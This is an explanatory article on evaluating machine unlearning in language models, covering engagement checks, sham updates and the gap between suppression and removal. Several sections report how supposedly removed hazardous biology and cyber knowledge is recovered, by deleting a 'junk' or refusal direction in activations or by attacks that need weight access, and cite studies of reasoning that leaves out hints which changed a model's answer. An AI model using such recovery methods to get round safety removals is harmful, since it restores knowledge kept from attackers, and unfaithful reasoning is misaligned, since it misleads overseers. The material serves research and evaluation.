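# Checking that unlearning took effect: positive controls and engagement checks in unlearning evaluations

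## What an unlearning evaluation compares

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model while preserving its other abilities. Much of the current work concerns large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). These models store what they learn in billions of numerical weights. No single weight holds a given fact, so an engineer cannot delete the fact like a row in a database. Engineers usually train the model a little further with an objective that works against the unwanted material, or edit the weights directly, and then test whether the material is gone.

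Privacy law first motivated unlearning research. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation provides for erasure of personal data in specified circumstances. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, point out that deleting the source record does not show whether a model already trained on it still reflects it, and that the law does not define a test. The other main motive is to remove hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, want providers to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks before they serve a model, so that a user who gets past its refusals still cannot obtain that knowledge from it. Developers also try to remove unwanted behaviour, such as toxic output, and *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) applies unlearning to outdated programming interfaces. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025),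 in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, regard privacy as the most viable use because the target is an identifiable piece of data. They doubt that unlearning can control capabilities, since a model may rebuild a dangerous one from harmless knowledge it retains.

### The sets and the models

The *forget set* is the examples, facts or behaviour that the procedure should remove, and the *retain set* is whatever should survive. For a deletion request, the forget set is in principle the records that someone wants erased, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. The split is harder to make for hazardous knowledge. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a fact or capability may derive from records that nobody can identify, so a convenient forget set can leave out documents that taught the model the same thing.

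The retain set is even harder to specify. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines it as every fact disjoint from the target, which no dataset can list, so experimenters use stand-ins. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, combines text on subjects close to the forget set with general text from Wikipedia. The choice of stand-in affects what the model retains. When Li and colleagues used only general Wikipedia text, their unlearned model kept its college biology but lost much of its introductory virology. They attributed this to the retain set, which they said did not mark where the hazardous material ended.

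Four models recur in the literature, under varying names:

- The *original model* is the model before unlearning.
- The *unlearned model* is what the procedure produces from it.
- The *retrained reference* comes from running the same training recipe again without the forget set, so the experimenter knows that it never learned from that set.
- The *relearned model* is the unlearned model after some further training, usually to see whether the missing knowledge comes back.

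Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a sequence that shows why one comparison is rarely enough. An original model answered 64.4% of a set of hazardous-biology questions correctly. After unlearning, it answered 29.9%. After further training on just five examples from the retain set, it was back at 62.4%. Someone who compared only the original and unlearned models would call the procedure a success, and someone who saw the relearned model would suspect that the knowledge had been there all along. (Feng and colleagues add a complication of their own, which is that the extra training may itself teach the model something about the answers.)

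That sequence has no retrained reference, which is typical. Retraining without the forget set is by definition the right answer to a deletion request, but repeating the whole training of a large model is expensive. Experimenters instead study unlearning in fine-tuning, a shorter stage of further training that adapts a finished model. In the TOFU benchmark, they fine-tune a model on biographies of 200 fictitious authors, try to unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and compare the result with a model fine-tuned only on the others. Gulati and Wunder do the same with real documents, 200 to forget and 800 to retain. Their reference is reliable only for the fine-tuning stage and can't show whether the underlying model was originally trained on the same documents.

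### Four ways of changing the model

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. *Gradient ascent* instead raises the loss on the forget set, so each step makes that text less probable. The updates do not weaken once the text has become improbable, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that a model under gradient ascent alone soon lost its general usefulness and wrote gibberish.

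*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) is their repair. It minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right],\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the probability of the unwanted answer $y$ under the current model divided by its probability under the original, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes improbable, so the push fades where it has already worked.

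*Representation misdirection* (RMU) targets the model's internal activations, the vectors that one of its layers computes while processing text. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes how training pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a random vector chosen in advance and keeps the activations on retain-set text near those of the original model.

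*Task-vector subtraction* begins by training a model towards the behavior to be removed. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on toxic comments, then subtracted a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original weights. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while a random vector of the same size had no effect.

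Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all train the model further, usually with an added term that protects performance on the retain set. They therefore also have the general effects of further training.

### What gets measured

Multiple-choice accuracy is the simplest score, and its baseline is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on WMDP's four-option questions. The 29.9% in the biology example is therefore 4.9 points above chance, down from 39.4 points before unlearning. The test has a little under 1,300 questions, so the standard error for random guessing is about 1.2 points. The remaining 4.9 points are probably not luck, though cues in the wording of the options could explain some of them. A score far below 25% would not indicate better unlearning, since a model needs some trace of the right answer to avoid it so consistently. Accuracy on the unlearned topic also needs to be compared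 with performance on knowledge the model should retain. Li and colleagues' method lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 1.5 points. A rival method lowered the MMLU score by 13.3 points and still left biology accuracy at 59.5%.

*Negative log-likelihood* picks up smaller changes, because it uses the probability that the model assigns to a text instead of a right-or-wrong mark. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

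$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(z_t\mid \text{the tokens before it}),$$

in *nats*, the unit that natural logarithms give. Suppose that the answer to a question about an invented author is three tokens long, and that the original model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The average is 0.34 nats per token. If the probabilities after unlearning are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.2, it is 1.94 nats. The model might still pick the right option on a multiple-choice test, since the right answer need only beat the wrong ones.

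*Perplexity* is the same quantity with the logarithm undone, $e^{\mathcal{L}}$. It is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. In the example it rises from 1.4 to 6.9. Experimenters often compute perplexity on ordinary text to look for damage, which a good unlearning score can hide. In Ilharco and colleagues' test, gradient ascent eliminated toxic output altogether, a better score than the task vector's, but only because the model no longer produced readable text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion.

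*Membership inference* tests whether someone who holds a record can tell from the model's behaviour that the model trained on it. The usual clue is a low loss. Evaluators summarise the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random forget-set record shows stronger signs of training than a random unseen one. If the losses are 1.2 and 2.0 on two forget-set records, and 1.8 and 2.4 on two unseen ones, the forget-set record has the lower loss in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 means the two groups look alike, while 0.1 is as revealing as 0.9, because an attacker can reverse the guess. This assumes that the unseen records are a fair comparison, but Gulati and Wunder found a benchmark whose records apparently were not.

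Some targets call for free-text answers, which a person or another model judges. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, suppressed models' recall of textbook algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, and then questioned the models about them. A judge model gave each response a 1 if it revealed no knowledge of the algorithm and a 0 otherwise. The *forgetting rate* is the percentage of responses that got a 1, and it averaged 96% for one of the models. But a refusal also got a 1, and the unlearning procedure began by training the models on refusal-style answers. The judge was also the same model that had supplied the rewards during unlearning. The 96% is therefore good evidence that the model stopped discussing the algorithms when asked, but weaker evidence that it no longer knew them.

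### Unlearning as a product and as a tool

How much that weakness matters depends on what the unlearning is for. In most work so far, the unlearned model is a *product*. Someone wants a model without a given person's data, or without virology that would help an attacker, and the evaluation tests whether they got one. The main result is the score on the forget set, even when it shows that the knowledge is still there.

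Zhao and colleagues use unlearning to test whether a language model could invent a famous algorithm, which can't be tested on a model that already knows it. They suppress the model's knowledge of the algorithm, then set a programming problem that calls for it. For 9 of the 20 algorithms, none of their three models solved the problem without hints. In this design, the forget-set score is a check that the unlearning worked, and the result of interest is whether the model can solve the problem afterward.

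Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, use the same approach to test whether the reasoning steps a language model writes before answering are the ones that produce its answer. They use NPO to unlearn one step at a time and see whether the answer changes. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes the general design as a falsifiable test of whether AI systems can make scientific discoveries, and presents it as useful whether the model succeeds or fails, but that holds only if the unlearning worked. A failure to unlearn is still a result when the unlearning method is being evaluated, but when unlearning is used to study something else, the failure leaves the original question unanswered, and the data may not show that it happened.

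Zhao and colleagues concede that unlearning does not guarantee full removal. Leftover knowledge could only raise the models' success rate, so they treat that rate as an approximate upper bound on inventiveness. But unlearning can also remove too much, and then the bound fails. Their main reassurance is that step-by-step hints raised one model's average success from 30.1% to 72.5%, so its general programming skill had evidently survived. Some algorithms fell far below that average. On Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route that uses every edge of a network once, the same model succeeded only 4.7% of the time even when given the steps, so its failure to invent the algorithm unaided is little evidence about its ability to invent.

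Experiments of this kind can go wrong in two ways, and both depend on whether the unlearning *engaged*, meaning that it changed the target in the tested model by more than ordinary further training would have. One error is to conclude that removing the target has no effect when the target was never changed. If a model gives the same answer after Tutek and colleagues unlearn a reasoning step, it may never have relied on that step, or the step may still be in its weights. Likewise, if a model seems to reinvent Dijkstra's algorithm after unlearning, the algorithm may never have been removed.

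The other error is to credit unlearning with a change that ordinary training caused. An answer that flips after a few rounds of unlearning might have flipped after a few rounds of training on anything. Scores can change even on material that was not in the training data. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors, its accuracy rose on held-out questions, even though the model predates the benchmark.

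## What it means for unlearning to have engaged

To measure engagement, the change that unlearning causes beyond the effect of ordinary further training, let $s(\theta)$ be the score on the targeted behaviour of a model with weights $\theta$, such as its accuracy on questions about the forget set, with the same prompts and settings as in the experiment itself. The model to measure is the *evaluated checkpoint*, $\theta_u$, which is the exact saved model on which the experimenter runs the reported test. The comparison is a *sham update*, $\theta_{\text{sham}}$. It starts from the same original model and goes through further training of the same length and with the same settings, but aimed at no target. The size of the engagement is

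$$E = s(\theta_{\text{sham}})-s(\theta_u).$$

Suppose the original model answers 60% of the questions correctly, the model given the sham update 55%, and the unlearned model 35%. The raw drop is 25 points, but 5 of them would have come from any training, so $E$ is 20 points. If the unlearned model had scored 54%, the raw drop would have been 6 points and $E$ only 1 point, which could easily be noise.

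An *engagement check* is a measurement of this kind that is separate from the experiment's main outcome. The term comes from experimental practice in other fields, and unlearning papers rarely use it. They report similar measurements under names such as "forget quality" or "forgetting rate". The studies below compare the unlearned model with the original or with a retrained reference, not with a sham update. The lack of a sham comparison matters much more when a score falls by 5 points than when it falls by 40.

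### From a finished run to missing knowledge

Someone who says that unlearning "worked" could mean any of five things:

1. The code ran to the end.
2. The weights moved.
3. The training loss moved in the intended direction.
4. The targeted behaviour changed under test conditions, beyond the effect of a sham update.
5. Nobody can recover the knowledge from the model any more.

Engagement is the fourth, and the fifth is *removal*. Each can hold while the next fails.

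A script can finish without an error and leave the weights as they were. One possible cause is rounding. Suppose that each training step should change a weight of 0.02 by 0.00001. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values in that range are about 0.00012 apart, so the computer rounds the weight back to its old value every time. (Many training programs keep a more precise copy of the weights to prevent this.)

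Weights can also change without affecting the target, as when Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a random vector from GPT-2 to no effect. Even a change in the right direction may have no visible effect at first. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) tested models made by mixing the weights of an original and an unlearned model in different proportions. Over much of the range, the mixed models behaved like the original, and strong forgetting began only near particular points. Word-for-word recall usually fell before knowledge of the content did. A run that stops early could therefore cover most of the distance in weights without engaging, or pass a check on verbatim recall while the model still knows the facts.

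Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a small transformer on text containing one invented secret until it completed the secret with a probability of 1.000. They then tried five unlearning methods on it. After one of them, gradient ascent, the probability was still 1.0, although the model's perplexity on other text had risen from 1.39 to 382. That is far worse than blind guessing, which would have given a perplexity of 43 because the model worked with only 43 different characters.

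The other four methods took the probability below 0.0002 (NPO, its variant SimNPO, RMU, and IDK, which trains the model to say it does not know). NPO's first step is identical to gradient ascent's, so gradient ascent probably failed more because of that run's settings than because of its objective. On Pythia-70M, a small public language model, gradient ascent suppressed memorised passages such as software licences by 62 nats per token and wrecked the model. RMU suppressed them by only 0.02 nats per token, a fall of about 2% in each token's probability, while perplexity on other text rose by half. RMU erased recall in the first model but barely reduced it in Pythia-70M, so a method's record elsewhere can't establish that a particular run engaged.

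A change in training loss may not affect test results if the training text and the test cover different things. WMDP supplies a collection of papers and other texts to unlearn, and multiple-choice questions to test the result. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether the right answers shared at least one longer word with the collection. For cybersecurity, only 46.1% did, and many of those matches were coincidences. A model can become very bad at predicting these texts and still know the answers to questions that don't depend on them.

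A score that should fall after unlearning can even rise. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) applied NPO to Qwen2.5-7B and measured how much its answers overlapped with reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap rose from 0.062 to 0.112 for one subject and from 0.113 to 0.167 for another. The original model had hardly reproduced the reference answers, so the score had little room to fall. Runs that produce no meaningful forgetting also distort averages. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that models forget facts from their original training more slowly than facts from fine-tuning. The difference shrank when averaged over eight methods, because some had produced no meaningful forgetting and others had destroyed the model.

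### Engagement without removal

Rupa and Andy also tested their five models with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. The probe perfectly distinguished memorised text from a similar control after all five procedures, including the four that had erased recall. On its own, this is weak evidence, because each model held only one secret and a probe trained on a single memorised text can succeed by recognising its words. Rupa and Andy say the experiment's design guaranteed a perfect score.

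A second version of the experiment, with nine secrets, is more informative because the probe had to classify a secret it had not trained on. In this version, a model that had memorised the secrets learned to imitate one that had not. The imitator's recall fell almost to zero and its perplexity matched the clean model's, yet the probe was still 92% accurate on it, against 66% at best on the clean model. Some trace of the memorisation had therefore survived without showing in the outputs. This does not show that anyone could recover the secret from that trace. When Rupa and Andy deleted the direction that a probe relied on in Pythia-70M, the model still recited its memorised passages almost as well as before, so the probe was detecting something other than what the model used to recite them.

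*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests unlearned image classifiers by inserting the original model's internal features for the forgotten class. If the unlearned model then recognizes the class, the paper counts the class as suppressed rather than deleted. But because the features come from the original model, this result shows that the unlearned model's later layers can still use them, not that the unlearned model still computes them.

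Harder questioning tests more directly whether knowledge is recoverable. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) compared five methods on the WMDP questions. On the biology set, Llama-3-8B scored 69.1% before unlearning, 25.0% after RMU and 26.1% after SimNPO. Both scores after unlearning are practically at chance, and the drop is far larger than a sham update would plausibly cause. The paper then applied several tests designed to draw out the missing knowledge and recorded the best score from any of them. The RMU model reached 28.1% and the SimNPO model 60.1%, a difference that the ordinary scores did not show.

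Some of SimNPO's recovery could come from the harder test itself, because such a test can supply the knowledge it is supposed to detect. Feng and colleagues used one to raise a small model's accuracy on the biology questions from 39.9% to 53.8%, though that model had not undergone unlearning. The RMU model, meanwhile, may have scored low on the harder tests because it can no longer do biology. Its accuracy on 100 safe questions that Diamant and colleagues wrote about neighbouring biology fell from 100% to 26%, which is chance level. That can't be the whole explanation, since the SimNPO model did almost as badly on the safe questions, at 29%, and its score on the hazardous ones still recovered.

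Recovery also depends on what access the person attempting it has. For another method on the same model, the best test that required access to the weights raised accuracy from 27.4% to 62.5%, while the tests that used only conversation left it at chance. A claim of removal is therefore incomplete without the level of access it assumes.

The standard for removal is a reference model retrained without the forget set. That model can also learn the forget set, so the test is whether the unlearned model learns it more easily than the reference does. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compares an unlearned model with the original to measure how much it changed, and with retrained models to check whether the change is consistent with forgetting. The paper applies this to image classifiers, using ten retrained models to allow for variation between training runs. A method called SCRUB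 looked ideal when judged by accuracy, with 0% on the forgotten class and 99.0% on the rest, against 0% and 98.7% for a retrained model. But the SCRUB model's activations on the forgotten images were less similar to those of the retrained models (0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the original model's had been (0.58).

So a bigger change does not necessarily bring a model closer to removal. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found the same in language models. Gradient ascent and NPO pushed the forget-set loss too high and moved the models away from the retrained reference. On TOFU, their models ended up at least seven times as far from that reference as those produced by methods that try to restore the model's earlier predictions.

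*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a scale from behavioural suppression, through weakened internal representations, to "true forgetting", where the model behaves like a retrained one. Even the lowest grade assumes that the behaviour has changed, and an engagement check tests whether a run has changed it at all.

### Hard cases

A model that outputs gibberish can satisfy the definition of engagement. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), a model answered questions with "always always always" after gradient ascent. All its forget-set scores fell to their minimum, which would maximize $E$, but it answered retain-set questions the same way. This is *global damage*, a broad loss of ability that lowers the target score along with everything else. The targeted behaviour did change, but the retain-set score shows that researchers can't use this model to study the target in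 particular.

A model may also produce nonsense only on the material it was meant to forget. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models refused none of the 400 forget-set questions. Their answers degenerated instead, but only on questions of that kind. The benchmark's forget score did not penalise this, because any text that fails to reproduce the answer scores well.

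Researchers found in 2024 that RMU owes much of its effect to incoherence of this sort. The informal note *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* compared Zephyr-7B with the RMU version that Li and colleagues had released. Questions about hazardous biology or cybersecurity drew line breaks and sentence fragments from the RMU model. The training had taught it to add a large random vector to its activations on such questions, and this "junk" drowned out the rest. The researchers estimated the junk's direction from the average difference between the two models' activations on hazardous prompts. They then removed that component from every activation vector $h$:

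$$h' = h-(h\cdot\hat{\jmath})\,\hat{\jmath},$$

where $\hat{\jmath}$ is a vector of length 1 in the junk direction. The model became mostly coherent again, and it regained about 71% of its lost score in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Subtracting one direction for each subject can hardly teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions, so the knowledge behind the recovered points was almost certainly there all along. The rest of the score did not return. The note takes this as a sign of deeper unlearning, though its preliminary experiments on how that happened were inconclusive.

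If the goal of unlearning was to stop the model from stating a fact, a refusal is the intended result. If the goal was to make the model unable to use the fact, the test has to rule out refusal, either by forcing a choice between answers or by measuring the probability of the right one. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) separates forgetting from refusal in models that handle both images and text. Without the part of the training that targets knowledge, the model still refused reliably but showed less forgetting on forced-choice questions.

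*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) instead treats confident wrong answers as obfuscation, and refusal together with chance-level uncertainty between the options as true unlearning. The uncertainty is better evidence than the refusal, because a model can learn to refuse without losing any knowledge. Refusal can also spread to subjects that the model should still discuss. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained a model to answer "No idea" about certain topics and then collected 4,000 answers on neighbouring ones. Only 4.2% were refusals or garbled refusals, but the rate varied from 0.5% on space missions to 9.0% on subjects close to the Cod Wars, a fishing dispute between Britain and Iceland.

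Some models fail mostly on the phrasings used in unlearning. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found high error rates on the questions used for unlearning and much lower rates on rewordings of the same claims. Engagement would therefore look strong when tested with the training questions but might be almost absent when tested with reworded ones, so the definition specifies test conditions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that multi-step reasoning questions often recovered more of the missing knowledge than direct questions did.

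Unlearning can extend beyond the questions used in training. *REDaCT* (2026) tested this with indirect questions that each covered about three of the trained ones. The original model revealed forget-set content in reply to every indirect question, so the questions could detect it. The unlearned model revealed none. But REDaCT trains models to refuse, so this result only shows what the model will say.

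The answer format can make as much difference as the wording. In the study of scientific claims, unlearning harmed true-or-false answers more than fill-in-the-blank ones, where the model has to produce the missing words. Feng and colleagues found that a harder test restored nearly all of a model's accuracy when they scored the letter of the chosen option, but little of it when they scored the text of the answer. If a model's multiple-choice score collapses but it still states the facts in free text, unlearning has engaged for a multiple-choice experiment but not for one in which the model writes essays or programs. A multiple-choice check would wrongly pass the model for the second kind of experiment.

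### Which claims need removal

Engagement is enough when the claim is about behaviour. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses unlearning to make a model answer like a beginner. Accuracy was about 0.75 after the model unlearned 10% of the material and below 0.5 from 40% onward, while the original model stayed at about 0.85. The knowledge can remain in the weights as long as the model doesn't use it in its answers. However, the comparison lacks a sham update. The original model's steady score shows that the test was stable, but that model had no further training, so the comparison can't show how much of the decline any further training would have caused.

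Other experiments that use unlearning as a tool need more than engagement. If one of Zhao and colleagues' models solves a shortest-path problem after unlearning Dijkstra's algorithm, the claim that it invented the solution requires that the algorithm was removed from the model. If the model fails, it is enough that unlearning engaged and left its general programming ability intact.

A developer's claim that hazardous knowledge is gone also requires removal that holds against people with whatever access they will actually have. One of RMU's developers replied to the 2024 note that their paper had mostly considered outsiders who reach a model through the provider's interface. The note reported work done with access to the weights. Once a developer publishes the model, anyone has that access, and a low score under ordinary questioning offers little protection.

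Deletion requests call for a different standard of removal because they cover particular records. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely, notes that even a model retrained without the forget set may produce similar text if the same information remains elsewhere in its training data. That result is correct for a deletion request but a failure for hazardous knowledge, which an attacker can use regardless of which document the model learned it from.

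## Why a null result means little unless the intervention engaged

Engagement matters most when an experiment ends in a *null result*, a finding of no detectable change in the main outcome. If a model gives the same answer after a researcher has unlearned a step of its written reasoning, she may want to conclude that the model never relied on the step. Written out in full, her argument is:

1. If behaviour B depends on knowledge K, removing K will change B.
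2. The procedure removed K.
3. B did not change.
4. Therefore, B does not depend on K.

The argument is valid, but the null result establishes only one of its premises, that B did not change. Unless we also know that the procedure removed K, we can conclude only that either B does not depend on K or K is still there. For example, a training script that saved the wrong file would produce the same null result.

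An engagement check can more easily refute the claim that knowledge was removed than prove it, because a model's behaviour can change while the knowledge remains. The check also can't show that removing K would have changed B, because a model with two ways of reaching an answer can lose either one and still give that answer.

### How much a null result is worth

An invented example shows how doubt about engagement weakens the evidence. Let $D$ be the claim that B depends on K, $p$ its probability before the experiment, and $e$ the probability that the intervention engaged, which here means that it put K out of the model's reach. Suppose that a null result has probability 0.1 if B depends on K and the intervention engaged, and 0.9 otherwise. (It is not 1 because noise or side effects sometimes change B anyway.) If engagement is independent of $D$, Bayes' rule gives

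$$P(D\mid\text{null})=\frac{p\,[0.1e+0.9(1-e)]}{p\,[0.1e+0.9(1-e)]+0.9\,(1-p)}.$$

If the starting probability that B depends on K is $p=0.5$ and the intervention certainly engaged, a null result lowers that probability to 0.10. If the probability of engagement is only 0.3, the bracket is 0.66, and the probability that B depends on K falls to 0.33/0.78, or about 0.42. If the intervention certainly did not engage, the probability stays at its starting value of 0.50.

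Even a one-in-ten doubt about whether the intervention engaged nearly halves the strength of the evidence. If engagement is certain, a null result is nine times as likely when B does not depend on K as when it does. If the probability of engagement is 0.9, that ratio falls to five.

A better test of B can't make up for this. Even if the test always detected an effect when B depended on K and the intervention engaged, a null at $e=0.3$ would lower the probability that B depends on K to 0.41 instead of 0.42. Repeating the experiment doesn't help much either if every run uses the same settings, so that all of them engage or none does. The probability stays above 0.41 however many nulls the researcher collects. If she instead learned enough about her procedure to raise $e$ to 0.9, a single null would lower the probability to 0.17.

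### Unlearning the steps of an argument

Tutek and colleagues designed their experiment with this problem in mind. They call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Four small models answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets, writing roughly eight sentences of reasoning per question. For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of the model and applied five steps of NPO to the sentence's content words. They then asked the question again without letting the model write any reasoning, so it had to rely on its weights. If unlearning any single sentence changed the answer, they counted the reasoning as faithful.

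They write that the faithfulness test makes sense only if the intervention succeeded, and they check this with two measurements. *Efficacy* is the proportional fall in the length-adjusted probability that the model gives to the unlearned sentence, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.30 is an efficacy of 40%. *Specificity* is the share of 20 other questions from the same dataset on which the model's answer stays the same. Across the sixteen model-dataset pairs, average efficacy ranged from 18.7% to 72.1% and specificity from 94.8% to 99.5%. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.3 points.

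These checks are good by the standards of the field, but they leave gaps. Efficacy measures the probability of the same words that the training made less likely, so the model may have lost the sentence but kept the fact. The published figures are also averages, whereas each null result concerns a single sentence. An average of 40% could include many sentences that the procedure hardly affected.

The differences in efficacy make it hard to compare models. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, unlearning changed the answer for 71% of Llama-3.2-3B's pieces of reasoning and 22% of Phi-3's. Efficacy was also lower for Phi-3, at 18.7% compared with 36.3% for the Llama model, so the smaller share of changed answers may not mean that Phi-3's answers depend less on its reasoning.

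A preliminary run on 30 questions suggests that this explains much of the gap. With a stronger setting, Phi-3's efficacy rose to 39.6%, and 53% of its reasoning now counted as faithful, against 70% for the Llama model at a similar efficacy. The gap had shrunk from 49 points to 17, which could be chance in samples of that size. (Some of the extra changes may be damage. Specificity at the stronger setting was 92.8%, below the researchers' limit of about 95%, so they did not use it in the main experiment.)

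Tutek and colleagues give three possible explanations for an unchanged answer. The unlearning may have missed how the model actually reached the answer, the model may have had several ways to reach it, or the reasoning may have been unfaithful. An unchanged answer therefore isn't enough to show that the reasoning was unfaithful, so they treat their faithfulness score as a lower bound and do not count these cases as unfaithful.

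Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied the method to another model, Gemma-3-4B. To choose a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, they tried several on school science questions:

| Learning rate | Efficacy | Specificity | Reasoning that counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.8% | 100.0% | 3.3% |
| 0.000005 | 26.9% | 96.5% | 26.7% |
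| 0.00001 | 48.1% | 88.6% | 80.0% |
| 0.0001 | 78.7% | 30.8% | 100.0% |

At the lowest rate, almost none of Gemma's reasoning looks faithful, because the training barely changed the model. At the highest rate, all of it looks faithful, but the model also changed its answer to 69% of the unrelated questions. The original model's reasoning is the same across the rows.

Zaman and Srivastava's main experiment tested cases where a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer but the model's reasoning did not mention it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, 13% of Gemma's reasoning on one dataset counted as faithful, compared with 94% of Llama-3.2-3B's. They take Gemma's generally lower scores as a sign that its reasoning is less closely tied to what its weights contain. But efficacy in the professor-hint comparison was 13% for Gemma and 32% for Llama, so much of the difference may come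 from weaker unlearning.

In another of their results, on StrategyQA, 42% of Gemma's reasoning counted as faithful when black squares marked the suggested answer, but only 3% (4 of 155 cases) did when the hint was in a metadata tag. Efficacy was about 28% and specificity about 98% in both conditions, so weaker unlearning on average can't explain the lower score. This check makes the 151 null results with the metadata tag more informative than those with the professor's hint, though they still don't rule out that the model had a second route to the answer.

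Misreading such nulls can now also affect training. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to prefer reasoning that scores well on a version of this test. If an unlearning run fails, the model could learn to avoid reasoning that was faithful.

### When recall looks like discovery

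*Unlearning as Ablation* proposes removing a known theorem or algorithm from a model, giving the model basic axioms or tools, and asking it to derive the result again. A proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs) or a hidden set of tests judges the attempt. The paper counts success as evidence that the model can generate knowledge and not just retrieve it, but failed unlearning would also produce a success, because the model could still retrieve the result.

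If a model can still produce a theorem after an attempt to make it unlearn that theorem, this null result suggests that the ability does not depend on memory, provided the unlearning took effect. Otherwise, the model may have recited the theorem from memory.

To prevent this, the paper proposes that the experimenter remove the result's whole *forget-closure*, which includes every statement and paraphrase of the result, as well as the lemmas and chains of reasoning that lead to it. The experimenter then checks for remaining knowledge with reworded questions, multi-step questions, probes of the model's activations and brief retraining. It is a position paper with no experiments, and at least two difficulties would arise in practice.

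The forget-closure has no natural boundary. A theorem follows from the axioms, so a literal reading of the definition would include the axioms, which the model needs for the trial. The experimenter therefore has to choose what to leave in. Removing too little lets the model recall the result or piece it together from fragments, but if she removes too much, a failure shows only that the model lacked what it needed to derive the result.

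A leakage test can also penalise real discovery. A multi-step question asks for something that follows from the removed result, so a model that can derive the result afresh may well answer it, and the audit would count the answer as leftover memory. Questions about facts that nobody could derive, such as the inventors' names, avoid this problem, but a model can forget the names and still remember the method.

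The same doubt applies to the successes that Zhao and colleagues report. After unlearning Dijkstra's algorithm, Gemma-4-12B still succeeded in 88.3% of its attempts at programming problems designed for that algorithm. Its average forgetting rate was 90%, but both the unlearning and the measurement of forgetting used questions about the algorithms. The researchers kept the programming problems out of the training so that the model would not start refusing them. Such problems may therefore still trigger recall of Dijkstra's algorithm, so the 88.3% success rate could reflect either invention or memory.

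### One usable test out of six

The same reasoning applies to interventions other than unlearning. An informal 2026 study tested whether unlearned models still have their hazardous knowledge but refuse to reveal it. It used six published checkpoints of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each from a different unlearning method. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. If refusal keeps a model's score on the WMDP biology questions low, deleting that direction should raise the score.

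The study first checked that the deletion worked by estimating a refusal direction for each checkpoint and deleting it on harmful requests not used in the estimate. This worked cleanly for only one checkpoint, from a variant of RMU called ILU-RMU, where the refusal rate fell from 98% to 0%. Deleting the direction did not raise this checkpoint's biology score. The 95% confidence interval excluded gains of more than 1.4 points, while the checkpoint scored about 39 points below the original model. Refusal therefore accounts for very little of the drop in that checkpoint's score.

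This null is stronger because the score did rise after a different deletion. Deleting a "junk" direction from the same checkpoint, as researchers had done with Zephyr-7B in 2024, raised the score from 34.3% to 57.9%, although fewer than half of the newly correct answers that the study examined came with reasoning that supported them. But the score comes from a forced choice between four options, so the null can't show whether refusal hides knowledge when the model answers freely.

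The results from the other five checkpoints were uninterpretable. In the plain RMU checkpoint, the deletion only partly reduced refusals. Another model refused none of the harmful requests even before the deletion. The remaining three produced text too degenerate for refusal to be measured meaningfully. Without the check on refusal, an unchanged biology score in any of these models could have been mistaken for evidence that refusal was not masking its knowledge.

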